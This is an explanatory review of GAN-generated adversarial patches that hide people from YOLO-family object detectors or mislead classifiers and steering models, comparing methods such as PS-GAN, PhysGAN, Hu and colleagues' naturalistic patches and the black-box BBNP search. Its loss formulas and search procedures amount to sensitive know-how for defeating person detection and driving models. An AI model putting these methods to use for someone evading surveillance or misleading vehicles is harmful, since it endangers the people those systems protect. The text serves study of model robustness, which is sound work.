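# GAN-generated adversarial patches in object detection and whether their images can be recognised

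## Object detectors, adversarial patches and image generators

An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted image region optimised to make a vision model give wrong output. A patch worn on a shirt, for example, can stop a camera system from registering the wearer as a person. Early patches looked like garish noise. From about 2019, researchers began to make them with generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator, hoping that a patch could pass for an ordinary picture of a dog or a flower and still work. Many of the results looked strange, and some no longer showed the dog or the flower. The phrase "can be recognised" is ambiguous for such pictures, because a detector and a human viewer can each fail to recognise them in different ways.

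### From an image to a list of boxes

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a category and a score. Much of the work on patches targets detectors of the YOLO family, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced in *You Only Look Once*. Older systems ran a classifier over many candidate regions of an image, whereas YOLO passes the whole image through one neural network once. The network lays a grid over the image and outputs a few candidate boxes for each cell, using features from the entire image for each box. This helps explain how a patch on a man's chest can affect the box around his whole body.

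Each candidate box is a short list of numbers. Four give its position and size. One is the objectness, the score that the box contains any object at all. The rest are class probabilities, one per category, which give the likelihood that the object, if there is one, is a person, a dog, a bus and so on. Redmon and Farhadi (2016) presented the second version, YOLOv2, in *YOLO9000*. It outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 candidates per image.

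A detector's categories come from its training data, which is often COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled categories. *YOLO – You only look 10647 times* (2022) explains that a YOLO model trained on COCO therefore gives 85 numbers per box: four for the box, one for objectness and 80 for the categories. The 10,647 in the title is the number of candidate boxes per image in a later version of YOLO with three grids. The COCO categories include "dog" and "teddy bear", but there is none for flowers.

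To get from candidates to detections, the software multiplies the two kinds of score:

$$\text{score for "person"} = \text{objectness} \times P(\text{person} \mid \text{object})$$

It then discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, and where several boxes cover the same object it keeps the best one.

Suppose a man is wearing a shirt with a picture of a dog on the chest. If the picture is harmless, his box might have, to use invented numbers, an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability for "person" of 0.95. The product is about 0.86, so a detector with a threshold of 0.4 reports a person. If the picture is an adversarial patch that lowers the objectness to 0.3, the product drops to about 0.29 and the box disappears. The patch could instead leave the objectness unchanged and lower the probability of "person" to 0.2 while raising "teddy bear" to 0.7, in which case the box stays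 but has the wrong label. In both cases, the patch only has to bring the score for "person" below the threshold, and other traces of the man can remain in the detector's output.

In YOLOv3, a fall in the "person" score is less closely tied to a rise in the "teddy bear" score. The review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) explains that YOLOv3 scores each category separately, so one box can have several labels or no confident label.

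### How papers score an attack

The usual measure of detection quality is mean average precision (mAP). A detector's box counts as correct if it has the right category and sufficiently overlaps a reference box, which marks where an object is. A common rule is that the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference boxes that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more objects but also produces more false alarms. As the threshold changes, precision and recall form a curve, and the area under it is the average precision for one category. mAP is the mean over all categories. Papers on hiding people usually score only the category "person", so their mAP equals the average precision for that category.

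Human annotators usually supply the reference boxes. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, instead used the detector's own output on the unaltered images. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) did the same in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*. The detector's mAP is therefore 100% by construction when nobody wears a patch, and a lower mAP under attack means a stronger attack.

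Measuring recall against the people a detector finds in clean images is a sensible way to separate the effect of the patch from the detector's ordinary mistakes, but it changes what the figure means. If a set of photographs contains 100 people and the detector finds 90 of them in the clean images, only those 90 count towards recall. If it still finds 45 of those 90 when everyone wears a patch, its recall is 50%, although it now misses 55 of the 100 people. Two detectors can therefore have the same recall but miss different numbers of people.

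The score can also fall simply because any sheet of paper on the chest hides part of the body. Thys and colleagues tested a patch of random noise as a control, and Hu and colleagues used plain grey and white patches as well. A patch counts as adversarial only to the extent that it lowers the score more than these controls do.

Both groups tested on INRIA Person, a set of pedestrian photographs that Hu and colleagues describe as having 614 training images and 288 test images. Thys and colleagues preferred it to COCO because its full-length figures resemble what a surveillance camera films. COCO labels even a single hand as a person, which leaves no consistent place to put a patch.

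### The pixel-optimised patch of 2019

Earlier attacks on detectors had concentrated on stop signs, which all have the same shape and nearly the same colour. People vary in build, clothing, skin colour and posture, and a patch has to work on all of them. Thys and colleagues tried to hide people from YOLOv2 with a printed cardboard patch, about 40 cm square, held in front of the body. Their patch is pixel-optimised, meaning that the search adjusts its pixels directly, without an image generator.

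The patch starts as random pixels. YOLOv2 first marks the people in the training images. A program then rotates the current patch by up to 20 degrees either way, rescales it, alters its brightness and contrast, and adds noise, because a printed patch in front of a real camera will undergo all of these changes. It pastes the patch at a fixed position relative to each person's box and runs the detector on the altered images. The program then calculates how a small change to each pixel in the patch would affect the detection scores, and changes the pixels to lower them. The cycle repeats, with the detector's weights fixed throughout.

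What the search minimises is a weighted sum:

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The attack term $L_{obj}$ is the highest detection score left in the image. The non-printability score $L_{nps}$ sums each pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour. The total variation $L_{tv}$ sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth transitions over grain. Thys and colleagues set the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by experiment.

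Thys and colleagues tried three versions of the attack term: objectness alone, the class probability of "person" alone, and the product of the two. Objectness alone worked best, with the detector finding about 26% of the people it had found on clean images, compared with 87% when they carried random noise. The versions that included the class probability tended to change "person" into another COCO category. In one run on the product, the patch came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues saw this as a drawback, since a patch that works by resembling a teddy bear should transfer poorly to a detector whose training data contain no teddy bears. The optimisation had no target image, but it produced a recognisable object because one way to lower a box's score for "person" is to raise its score for another class.

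That was an exception, because nothing in the sum above rewards resemblance to a real object, and the smoothness term only evens out neighbouring pixels. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner, 2022) describes patches made in this conventional way, including that of Thys and colleagues, as chaotic, brightly coloured and closer to random noise than to any real object. Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker who wears such a pattern attracts attention and is likely to get caught before the attack can be of any use.

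An attacker cannot hide a physical patch by making its pattern fainter. Digital attacks often succeed by altering the image file in ways too small to see. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* that printing, lighting, distance and the limits of cameras wipe out such fine detail, so a physical attack needs a plainly visible pattern. To avoid suspicion, that pattern has to look like something people expect to see, such as a picture of a dog on a shirt.

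### Generators that turn numbers into pictures

GANs offered a supply of such pictures. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$, the latent vector, and outputs an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real one from the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does. Formally, the two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

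$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first expectation is over real images $x$ and the second is over latent vectors. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the sum, by giving real images a high probability and generated ones a low probability, and adjusts the generator's weights to lower it. With unlimited capacity and ideal training, generated images would end up distributed exactly like real ones, and the discriminator could do no better than assign every image a probability of one half. In practice, training stops well short of that and often breaks down.

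After training, the discriminator is no longer needed. The generator is a function that turns a list of numbers into a picture, so someone making a patch can search over those numbers instead of over the pixels.

A plain GAN gives the user no direct control over what its images show. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Mirza and Osindero fed a category label to both networks during training. The discriminator then judges whether an image is real given its label, so images from a generator that ignored the label would be easy to identify as fake. The resulting class-conditional generator takes a label such as "dog", which sets the kind of object, and a latent vector, which determines everything else about the image.

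Three GANs recur in the literature on patches. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, an early design that made training more stable. It turns a latent vector of 100 numbers into an image of only 64 by 64 pixels. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, a much larger class-conditional generator trained on ImageNet at resolutions from 128 to 512 pixels a side. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) introduced StyleGAN2, which takes no category label and first converts the latent vector into a second vector that controls the image at each layer of the generator. Each trained StyleGAN2 model typically covers one kind of subject, such as faces or cars.

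ImageNet is a collection of photographs for classification, and its standard version has 1,000 categories. These differ from COCO's categories. ImageNet splits dogs into many breeds, while COCO has a single "dog" label, and ImageNet has a daisy category, which COCO lacks. So BigGAN can produce pictures of things that a COCO-trained detector has no label for.

Some of the oddness in a GAN patch may come from the generator alone. Brock and colleagues drew their latent vectors from a standard normal distribution, in which most numbers lie close to zero. When they redrew every number beyond a chosen limit, individual pictures improved but the collection became less varied. The quality of a GAN picture thus depends on where its latent vector lies. Karras and colleagues found blobs resembling water droplets in most images from the first StyleGAN and traced them to a flaw in the generator's design,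 not to any attack on a detector. A fair comparison therefore needs an ordinary output of the same generator next to the patch.

### Three meanings of "not recognised"

Return to the man in the dog shirt, and suppose that the dog is an adversarial patch from BigGAN.

The detector may miss the man, meaning that no box around him labelled "person" scores above the threshold. The attacker wants this result, and a low mAP under attack reflects it. Nguyen and colleagues count the attack as a success if the detector draws no box or draws one with a label other than human. The detector could even draw a box around the man's whole body and label it "dog". He would still have gone undetected as a person, and because the box covers the whole man, the label is weak evidence that the detector detected the picture on his shirt.

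Separately, the detector may fail to name the dog, meaning that it does not draw a box around the patch and label it "dog" with a score above the threshold. The mAP for "person" does not measure this. The detector can also fail for reasons other than the quality of the picture. The dog may take up only a few pixels when the man stands far from the camera, and if the shirt showed a daisy, a COCO-trained detector could not label it correctly however good the picture was, because COCO has no daisy class.

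Finally, people may be unable to tell that the shirt shows a dog. The detector's output cannot show whether they can, because a network and a person may interpret the same picture differently. The two agreed on the teddy-bear patch of Thys and colleagues, at least as far as its makers could judge. For an attacker who wants to pass unnoticed, how people see the patch matters much more than whether the detector finds a dog. Asking people how natural a patch looks is not quite the same as asking them what it depicts, because someone may accept a blotchy print as normal clothing without seeing a dog in it, or see the dog at once and find it grotesque.

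## How GANs were used to make patches

A GAN can produce a patch in two ways, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues divide the literature accordingly. Joint training updates the generator's weights during the attack until its images both look real and fool the target model. The other method freezes the weights of a generator already trained on ordinary images and searches for a latent vector whose image fools the model.

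The early joint-training methods attacked image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, or steering models, which output an angle. Neither kind of model draws boxes around objects, so fooling them is no evidence that a patch can stop a detector from drawing a box around a person. The two attacks on person detectors described below keep the generator frozen and search the images it can produce for an effective patch.

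### Training the generator and the attack together

*Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced PS-GAN, which takes an existing doodle, called the seed patch, and redraws it so that a classifier mislabels the traffic sign underneath. The method is based on the observation that signs in many old cities carry scrawls and stickers, so a scrawl that fooled a classifier would pass for ordinary vandalism.

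The generator in PS-GAN receives the seed patch and outputs an altered patch. Its input is thus a picture, where the generators described so far start from random numbers. A second network, a classifier trained on ImageNet, receives the image under attack. A technique called Grad-CAM then uses that network's gradients to find the region that matters most to its prediction, and the patch goes there. The discriminator compares clean images with patched ones and tries to tell them apart. Finally, the target classifier receives the patched image and outputs its label probabilities. Training solves

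$$\min_G \max_D \; L_{GAN} + \lambda L_{patch} + \gamma L_{adv}$$

$L_{GAN}$ is the standard GAN loss, with clean images as the real examples and patched images as the fake ones. $L_{patch}$ is the distance between the generator's output and the seed doodle, so it penalises changes to the doodle. $L_{adv}$ is the logarithm of the probability that the target classifier gives to the correct label, and lowering it makes the classifier err. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the trade-off between preserving the doodle and strengthening the attack.

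Liu and colleagues took their seeds from QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles in 345 categories, and pasted them on German traffic signs. In a second set of tests, they put apples, oranges and baseballs on ImageNet photographs of monkeys, dining tables, dogs and cats. The images were 128 pixels a side and the patches 16, so a patch covered about 1.5% of the image. The patches grew less like their seeds as training went on. The classifier's accuracy fell from 85.6% with the unaltered seed to 12.5% with the least distorted of the four altered patches they show, and only another 11 percentage points, to 1.5%, with the most distorted.

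After training, the generator turns new seeds into patches without further access to the target classifier. The supplement to *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (2019) claims that people can still recognise the attacked image with no doubt while deep learning models fail. This claim is about the image that carries the patch, such as a stop sign with a scrawl on it. Someone could read the sign without knowing that the scrawl began as a drawing of a backpack. The seed drawing was only 16 pixels a side, so it had little detail.

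In *PhysGAN*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019) attacked models that compute a steering angle from a car's camera images. They wanted a printed roadside advertisement that would make such a model steer wrongly the whole time the car was approaching it. The same poster therefore had to work in many frames, at different distances and angles and against a changing background.

For this reason their generator starts from video. The steering model's convolutional layers serve as an encoder that converts a slice of 20 frames into a feature vector, and the generator turns that vector into a rectangular picture. A program warps the picture to fit the four corners of the real sign in every frame, and the steering model runs on the altered video. The discriminator compares only the generated sign with the original advertisement, whereas the one in PS-GAN receives the whole scene.

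The full loss is $L_{GAN} + \lambda L_{ADV}$, where

$$L_{ADV} = \beta \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\, l_f\big(f(X_{orig}), f(X_{adv})\big)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the steering model, $X_{orig}$ and $X_{adv}$ are the original and altered video, and $l_f$ measures the difference between the two sets of steering angles. The term equals $\beta$ when the angles agree and falls towards zero as they diverge. Because it cannot go below zero, each further degree of steering error lowers it by less, which limits how much realism the generator can usefully trade for a larger error. The logarithm in PS-GAN has no lower bound.

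The advertisements were for McDonald's and the Apple Watch. In recordings of a car driving past the printed versions, the steering error reached 19.17 degrees, while the unaltered signs never caused an error above about 2.2 degrees. Kong and colleagues describe the generated signs as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but this is their own judgement. PhysGAN's task is also easier than generating a new image of a dog, because it only has to copy an existing advertisement.

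A third joint-training method is Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches, often shortened to IAP. In *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021) considered PS-GAN's patches still easy to spot on a road sign and set out to make a patch blend into the background. They had sketched the method a year earlier in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (Luo, Bai and Zhao, 2020). *IAP* (2025) uses the same abbreviation for a different method, the Invisible Adversarial Patch.

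Bai and colleagues train on a single image. Grad-CAM again selects the position, this time from the target classifier's own gradients if the attacker has access to them. The program then makes a series of copies of the image, from very small to full size, and gives each copy its own generator and discriminator. The generator for the smallest copy makes a coarse patch. The next one receives that patch, enlarged, together with fresh random noise, and adds finer detail, and so on up to full size. At each size the discriminator compares the clean image with the patched one. Training finishes one pair of networks and fixes their weights before it moves to the next. The loss at each size is

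$$L = L_{adv} + \alpha L_{GAN} + \beta L_{rec} + \gamma L_{tv}$$

The attack term $L_{adv}$ rewards a wrong label, and $L_{GAN}$ rewards a patched image that the discriminator classifies as clean. $L_{rec}$ penalises distance from a reference patch of the same size, and $L_{tv}$ is the total variation term from Thys and colleagues. Bai and colleagues also added a non-printability score so that the patches would still work when printed.

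The test images were 100 ImageNet photographs from ten categories. Each needed its own training, so each patch is specific to one photograph. Such a patch would not suit a shirt, because the background changes as the wearer moves. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compare the results to transparent masks. A patch of this kind depicts no category of object, so the question of whether viewers can recognise its image does not apply. It succeeds with human viewers if they do not notice it.

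Later work has continued to use joint training. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) proposes a conditional GAN for patches. It criticises earlier GAN methods because many of their generators take only random noise or a label as input, which gives the attacker little control over what the patch shows. Pavlitskaya and colleagues adapted joint training to attack the object detector YOLOv3.

### Searching the latent space of a frozen generator

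Researchers searched trained GANs for inputs that fool a model before they used this method to make patches. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trace the idea to Zhao and colleagues in 2018, who combined a trained GAN with a second network that converts data back into latent vectors. Zhao and colleagues' image experiments covered only classification. Hu and colleagues later applied the idea to patches that hide people from detectors.

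Their search begins with a latent vector $z$, which they draw at random from a standard normal distribution. With BigGAN, their main generator, this is a list of 120 numbers. BigGAN also needs a category, and they set its class vector, the part of the input that encodes the label, to "dog". The generator outputs a first patch

$$P = G(z)$$

which is 128 pixels a side. At this stage the patch is an ordinary BigGAN picture, and any hiding it does is accidental.

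Next, the detector locates the people in a training photograph, and the program pastes the patch over each person's clothing. As in the pipeline of Thys and colleagues, the program can also rotate, crease, blur or partly cover the patch to imitate real conditions. Many of these variations gave poor results, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the latent space is too limited to contain a picture that works under all of them. Training with blur or partial covering often became unstable and produced unrealistic patches, so they left both out of their other experiments. For the main tests, they trained and tested the patch facing straight ahead, without any of these variations.

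The detector then processes the altered photographs, and its output gives the detection loss:

$$L_{det} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \left[ D^j_{obj}(I'_i)\, D^j_{cls}(I'_i) \right]$$

Here $I'_i$ is the $i$-th altered photograph in a batch of $N = 8$. $D^j_{obj}$ is the objectness of candidate box $j$ and $D^j_{cls}$ is its class probability for "person", so their product is the box's score for "person". The loss is the highest such score in each photograph, averaged over the batch.

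Hu and colleagues used only the highest-scoring box in each photograph to calculate the loss, because this makes each iteration faster. If a photograph contains two people whose best boxes score 0.8 and 0.6 (invented numbers), only the 0.8 box enters the loss until its score drops below the other's. Both people wear the same patch, so a change that lowers one score will often lower the other too.

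The complete objective adds total variation:

$$L_{total} = L_{det} + 0.1\, L_{tv}$$

As with Thys and colleagues, neither term of the loss rewards resemblance to a real object. Because there is also no discriminator, any resemblance to a dog must come from the frozen generator and its fixed label.

To improve the patch, the program calculates how each of the 120 numbers affects the loss. It works backwards from the detector's scores to the pixels, as Thys and colleagues did, and then one stage further, through the generator:

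$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \left(\frac{\partial P}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial P}$$

The second factor lists how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel value, and the first converts those responses into a change in the latent vector. A 128 × 128 patch in three colours has 49,152 pixel values. A pixel-optimised search can adjust each of them separately, but here the search can adjust only the 120 numbers in the latent vector, and changing any one of them can alter the dog's shape, its fur and the background together. The search cannot find a speck of noise that would fool the detector unless the generator can produce a picture containing it.

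The last step moves $z$ and clips it:

$$z_t = \kappa\big(z_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L_{total}\big), \qquad \kappa(z)_i = \min(\max(z_i, -\tau), \tau)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\kappa$ performs the latent clipping by replacing any number above $\tau$ with $\tau$ and any number below $-\tau$ with $-\tau$. If $\tau$ were 2, a latent vector beginning (0.4, −2.7, 3.1) would become (0.4, −2, 2). Hu and colleagues print a plus sign before the gradient, which would raise the loss. They set out to minimise the loss, so the formula above has a minus sign. They describe the clipping as a limit on how far the search may travel from its starting point, but the formula limits each number's distance from zero, regardless of the starting vector.

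The cycle then repeats with a new batch, for up to 1,000 passes through the training photographs. Hu and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each number, with a learning rate of 0.01. Unless they state otherwise, $\tau$ is 50, a very loose limit since nearly all numbers from a standard normal distribution lie between −3 and 3.

The same procedure works with other categories and other generators. Hu and colleagues changed the class vector to make patches of a bulbul (a songbird), a penguin and a peacock. They also replaced BigGAN with a StyleGAN2 model trained on anime faces, which they chose because the patch would go on clothing. That generator takes 512 latent numbers and outputs a 512 × 512 pixel image.

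They targeted YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4, the smaller "tiny" versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, and Faster R-CNN, which is not a YOLO detector. YOLOv4-tiny was the default target. They trained one patch against three YOLO detectors at once. For the physical tests, they printed a 40 by 30 cm patch on a T-shirt.

Researchers have also used frozen generators to attack classifiers. In 2021, Doan and colleagues presented TnT, short for "universal naturalistic adversarial patches". According to Pavlitskaya and colleagues, it relies on a Wasserstein GAN, a variant with a different training loss, trained on pictures of flowers. The resulting patches resemble flowers. Unlike the patches of Bai and colleagues, they are meant to be universal, so that one patch works on many images. On ImageNet photographs, TnT fooled classifiers up to three times as often as LaVAN, an earlier attack with visible noise patches.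 The test did not involve finding people or drawing boxes.

### Attacking a detector from its outputs alone

Hu and colleagues' method needs the detector's weights because it calculates gradients through the whole network. An attacker would rarely have the weights of somebody else's surveillance system. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper removed this requirement in *Patch of Invisibility* (2023, revised October 2025) with their Black-Box Naturalistic Patch (BBNP) method. "Black-box" means that the attacker can submit images to the detector and read its outputs but cannot inspect its internals.

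BBNP also searches the latent space of a frozen BigGAN. To find out which way to move, it uses an evolution strategy, a method that tries many small random changes and learns from how well each one does. At every step it draws $n$ vectors of random noise $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, scales them by a small number $\sigma$ and adds each to the current latent vector. The generator turns the $n$ results into $n$ slightly different patches. The program pastes each patch on people in the training photographs, runs the detector and records the loss $L_i$. It then estimates the gradient as

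$$\tilde{\nabla} L = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\, \epsilon_i$$

An example with one latent number and two trials shows why this works. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.1, and that noise of +1 gives a loss of 0.6 and noise of −1 gives 0.4. The weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and dividing it by $n\sigma$ = 0.2 gives an estimate of 1. This is the slope between the two points, since the loss rose by 0.2 over a distance of 0.2, so the program lowers the latent number. With 120 numbers and random noise in all of them at once, any single trial is unreliable, but the weighted sum tends to give the right direction. The program takes a step against the estimated gradient and clips the result as Hu and colleagues do, but with a tighter limit of $\tau$ = 10.

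Estimating the slope along each of the 120 numbers separately would take two trials per number, or 240 patches per step. Lapid and colleagues used between 50 and 110. At 110 patches per step, a run of 1,000 steps takes 110,000 trials, which they treat as the attack's query budget. If the program scores every patch on several photographs, as their pseudocode indicates, the detector has to process many more images than that. The short latent vector helps this kind of search because random changes to tens of thousands of pixel values would give far less information about each one.

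Lapid and colleagues use a loss similar to that of Hu and colleagues, with the same weight of 0.1 on total variation, and add a term from an image classifier that favours patches resembling the chosen class. Their detection term adds up the scores of all detected people, while Hu and colleagues take only the highest. This probably makes little difference during the search, because Lapid and colleagues optimised on photographs with one person each.

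They also tried lowering objectness alone, which produced weaker patches than lowering the product of objectness and class probability. Thys and colleagues had found the opposite when they optimised pixels against YOLOv2. The two experiments used different detectors and search methods, and only one used a generator, so they do not show which loss is better in general.

The targets were five fairly small detectors: Tiny-YOLOv3, Tiny-YOLOv4, YOLOv5s, a version of SSD and a version of the transformer-based DETR. The loss depends on the detector's confidence scores, so the attacker still needs those as well as the boxes. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge this limit but note that many commercial interfaces return such scores.

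The evidence for printed BBNP patches is unclear. In *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (2023), a survey of their own group's work, Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues reported that printed patches had concealed people in real-world tests. In their revised paper, Lapid and colleagues report only digital tests and leave real-world settings to future work.

The table below lists the six methods. For TnT it follows the account by Pavlitskaya and colleagues.

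| Method | Generator | Target | What the attacker optimises | What constrains appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS-GAN, Liu and colleagues | Picture-to-picture network, trained during the attack | Classifiers of traffic signs and ImageNet photographs | Generator weights | Discriminator on the whole image; distance from the seed patch |
| PhysGAN, Kong and colleagues | Network fed with video features, trained during the attack | Steering models | Generator weights | Discriminator comparing the sign with the original advertisement |
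| Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches, Bai and colleagues | Series of networks from coarse to fine, trained on one image | ImageNet classifiers | Generator weights | Discriminator at each size; reference patch; total variation |
| Naturalistic patch, Hu and colleagues | Frozen BigGAN or StyleGAN2 | Person detectors | Latent vector, by gradients | Frozen generator; class vector (BigGAN only); clipping at ±50; total variation |
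| TnT | Frozen Wasserstein GAN trained on flowers | ImageNet classifiers | Latent vector | Frozen generator |
| BBNP, Lapid and colleagues | Frozen BigGAN | Person detectors | Latent vector, by evolution strategy | Frozen generator; class vector; clipping at ±10; total variation; added classifier |

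## Why the search distorts the depicted object

No term in the loss used by Hu and colleagues measures resemblance to a dog, so the search can make the patch look less like a dog if this lowers the detection score. Suppose two candidate patches are equally smooth, but a clear picture of a dog lowers the person's score to 0.5 and a brown smear lowers it to 0.4 (invented numbers). The smear has the lower loss, so the search moves towards it.

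The smoothness term does not preserve the dog. It penalises total variation, which is zero for a plain grey square and is raised by a dog's eyes, nose and fur. The term suppresses grain, and with a large enough weight it would suppress the dog's features too.

Only the generator's fixed label and the latent clipping then remain to preserve the dog. Hu and colleagues rely heavily on the label, writing that because their BigGAN is class-conditional, "it can guarantee that the generated patch is a certain class".

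### What the label can guarantee

BigGAN learned to generate images for the label "dog" from latent vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution. Training did not constrain what it generates for that label when the latent vector is far outside that distribution. The label is therefore more or less reliable for ordinary latent vectors, but the search can also use vectors for which it may not be.

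Even an ordinary vector can produce an image that does not match its label. Brock and colleagues report "class leakage" in partially trained BigGAN models, where images of one class have properties of another. Dogs are a favourable choice because BigGAN was better at generating dogs than crowds. Brock and colleagues attribute this to the large number of dogs in ImageNet and to dogs being distinguished mostly by texture. However, a patch could keep a furry texture after losing the animal's shape.

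BigGAN's design also gives a reason to expect the label to lose influence as the latent vector grows. The generator splits the vector into chunks of 20 numbers and joins each chunk to a list of 128 numbers that encodes the class. A linear layer then converts the joined list into gains and biases, which scale and shift the features inside one block of the network. For the gains, this amounts to

$$\text{gain} = 1 + A c + B z_k$$

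where $c$ is the class code, $z_k$ is the chunk of the latent vector, and $A$ and $B$ are weights that stay fixed after training. During the attack $c$ stays fixed too, so the class always contributes the same amount. The latent contribution grows in proportion to $z_k$. If the search makes a chunk ten times longer, $B z_k$ becomes ten times larger while $A c$ stays the same, and training had balanced the two only for ordinary vectors. This is an inference from the architecture rather than a measurement, and later layers may partly compensate.

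Hu and colleagues took their BigGAN from the code repository for *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (Voynov and Babenko, 2020), and that paper reports some measurements for the generator. Voynov and Babenko looked for directions in which shifting the latent vector has one clear effect, such as zooming in or changing the light. They then shifted 50,000 random latent vectors by the same amount and compared the resulting images with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images as a neural network encodes them. A lower FID means that the sets are more alike.

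Without any shift, the FID was 10.2. A shift of 12 raised it to 44.2 along the direction that moves the object vertically, but only to 15.3 along the direction that changes the lighting. Each direction has length one, so a shift of 12 is slightly longer than a typical latent vector. With a shift of 6, the FID stayed at or below 15.1 for all four listed directions. The damage therefore depends on direction as well as distance, and nothing in a search guided by a detector's scores favours the less damaging directions.

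FID scores a whole collection of images, so it cannot show whether a given picture still depicts its category. A set of clear pictures of dogs on blank white backgrounds would score badly, because real photographs seldom look like that. The class label does not guarantee what a BigGAN picture depicts either. Voynov and Babenko found a direction that removes the background and keeps the foreground object. When they applied it to the class "coral reef", which has no distinct foreground object, the whole image went blank, although the label was still "coral reef".

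They also noticed that after a very large shift, most of the generated images look almost the same regardless of the starting vector. The generator can therefore lose much of its variety far from the training range.

### How far clipping lets the search go

Clipping is meant to keep the latent vector within reasonable bounds. Whether it does depends on how the limit compares with ordinary vectors. The figures below, which neither attack paper gives, follow from the published settings and the normal distribution.

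A vector of 120 numbers from a standard normal distribution has a length (the square root of the sum of its squares) of about

$$\|z\| \approx \sqrt{120} \approx 11$$

The length has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so nearly all such vectors have lengths between 9 and 13. In about 72% of them, every number is between −3 and 3, and fewer than 1% contain a number above 4 or below −4.

Hu and colleagues set the limit $\tau$ to 50 by default. A vector with every number at 50 or −50 is allowed, and its length is

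$$50 \times \sqrt{120} \approx 548$$

or 50 times the typical length. Since hardly any ordinary vector contains a number beyond 4, this limit does nothing until the search is already far outside the training range. Lapid and colleagues used a limit of 10, which allows lengths up to about 110, or ten times the typical value. (They give the size of the latent vector as 120 in one place and 128 in another, but with 128 numbers the maximum is still only about 113.) Their limit is five times tighter and still very loose.

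Clipping also differs from the truncation that Brock and colleagues used to get better pictures from BigGAN. Truncation resamples any number beyond the limit, so most numbers remain small. With a limit of 2, a truncated vector of 120 numbers typically has a length of 9.6, slightly below normal. A search that clips at 2 can push every number to the limit, which gives a length of 21.9, twice the normal value. Good pictures from truncation are therefore weak evidence that clipping at the same limit preserves quality.

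Hu and colleagues' argument for clipping also needs correcting. They reason that a latent vector closer to the origin is more likely to give a realistic picture, because training used a standard normal distribution, whose density is highest at the origin. They are right about the density, but in 120 dimensions there is very little space near the origin and far more at greater distances. The two effects balance at a length of about 11, where nearly all the training vectors lie in a thin shell. Fewer than one in a million billion is shorter than half that length, so the generator has had practically no training on vectors near the origin.

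Brock and colleagues found that truncation towards zero improved individual pictures in some models but produced saturated, distorted colours in some of their larger ones. They made this problem less common by adding a training penalty that encourages the generator to respond smoothly. In their main series of training runs, 60% of the models with this penalty tolerated truncation, compared with 16% without it. Moving towards the origin can therefore be safe or even helpful, depending on how the generator was trained, but the density at the origin does not ensure it. The density argument is sounder as a warning against very long vectors, which a limit of 50 allows.

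A loose limit permits extreme vectors but does not show that the search reached them. The number of steps would not have prevented this. The Adam optimiser usually changes each number by at most about the learning rate per step, here 0.01, so a number needs about 5,000 steps to get from 0 to 50. With 614 training photographs in batches of eight, that takes about 65 passes through the data, and Hu and colleagues allowed 1,000. But a number moves that far only if the gradient keeps pushing it in the same direction, and they lowered the learning rate whenever the loss stopped changing.

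Lapid and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that their unclipped search left the ordinary range of latent values. They chose their limit of 10 by looking at patches made with and without clipping. That limit can change a patch only if some latent number passes 10 during the search, which practically never happens in an ordinary vector. However, the difference they saw could have come from chance variation between runs rather than from the clipping.

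A patch can also be distorted without an extreme latent vector. BigGAN makes some poor pictures from ordinary vectors, and a search that ignores appearance may settle on one of them because it confuses the detector. A tighter limit on the latent vector would not prevent this.

### Does a stronger attack need a stranger picture?

Hu and colleagues hold that there is "inevitably" a trade-off between how natural a patch looks and how well it works. They argue that adversarial attacks depend on distortions that happen to trigger a strong response in a detector. Training on large collections of photographs has already made detectors robust to most distortions that occur naturally, so the attack weakens as the patch becomes more natural.

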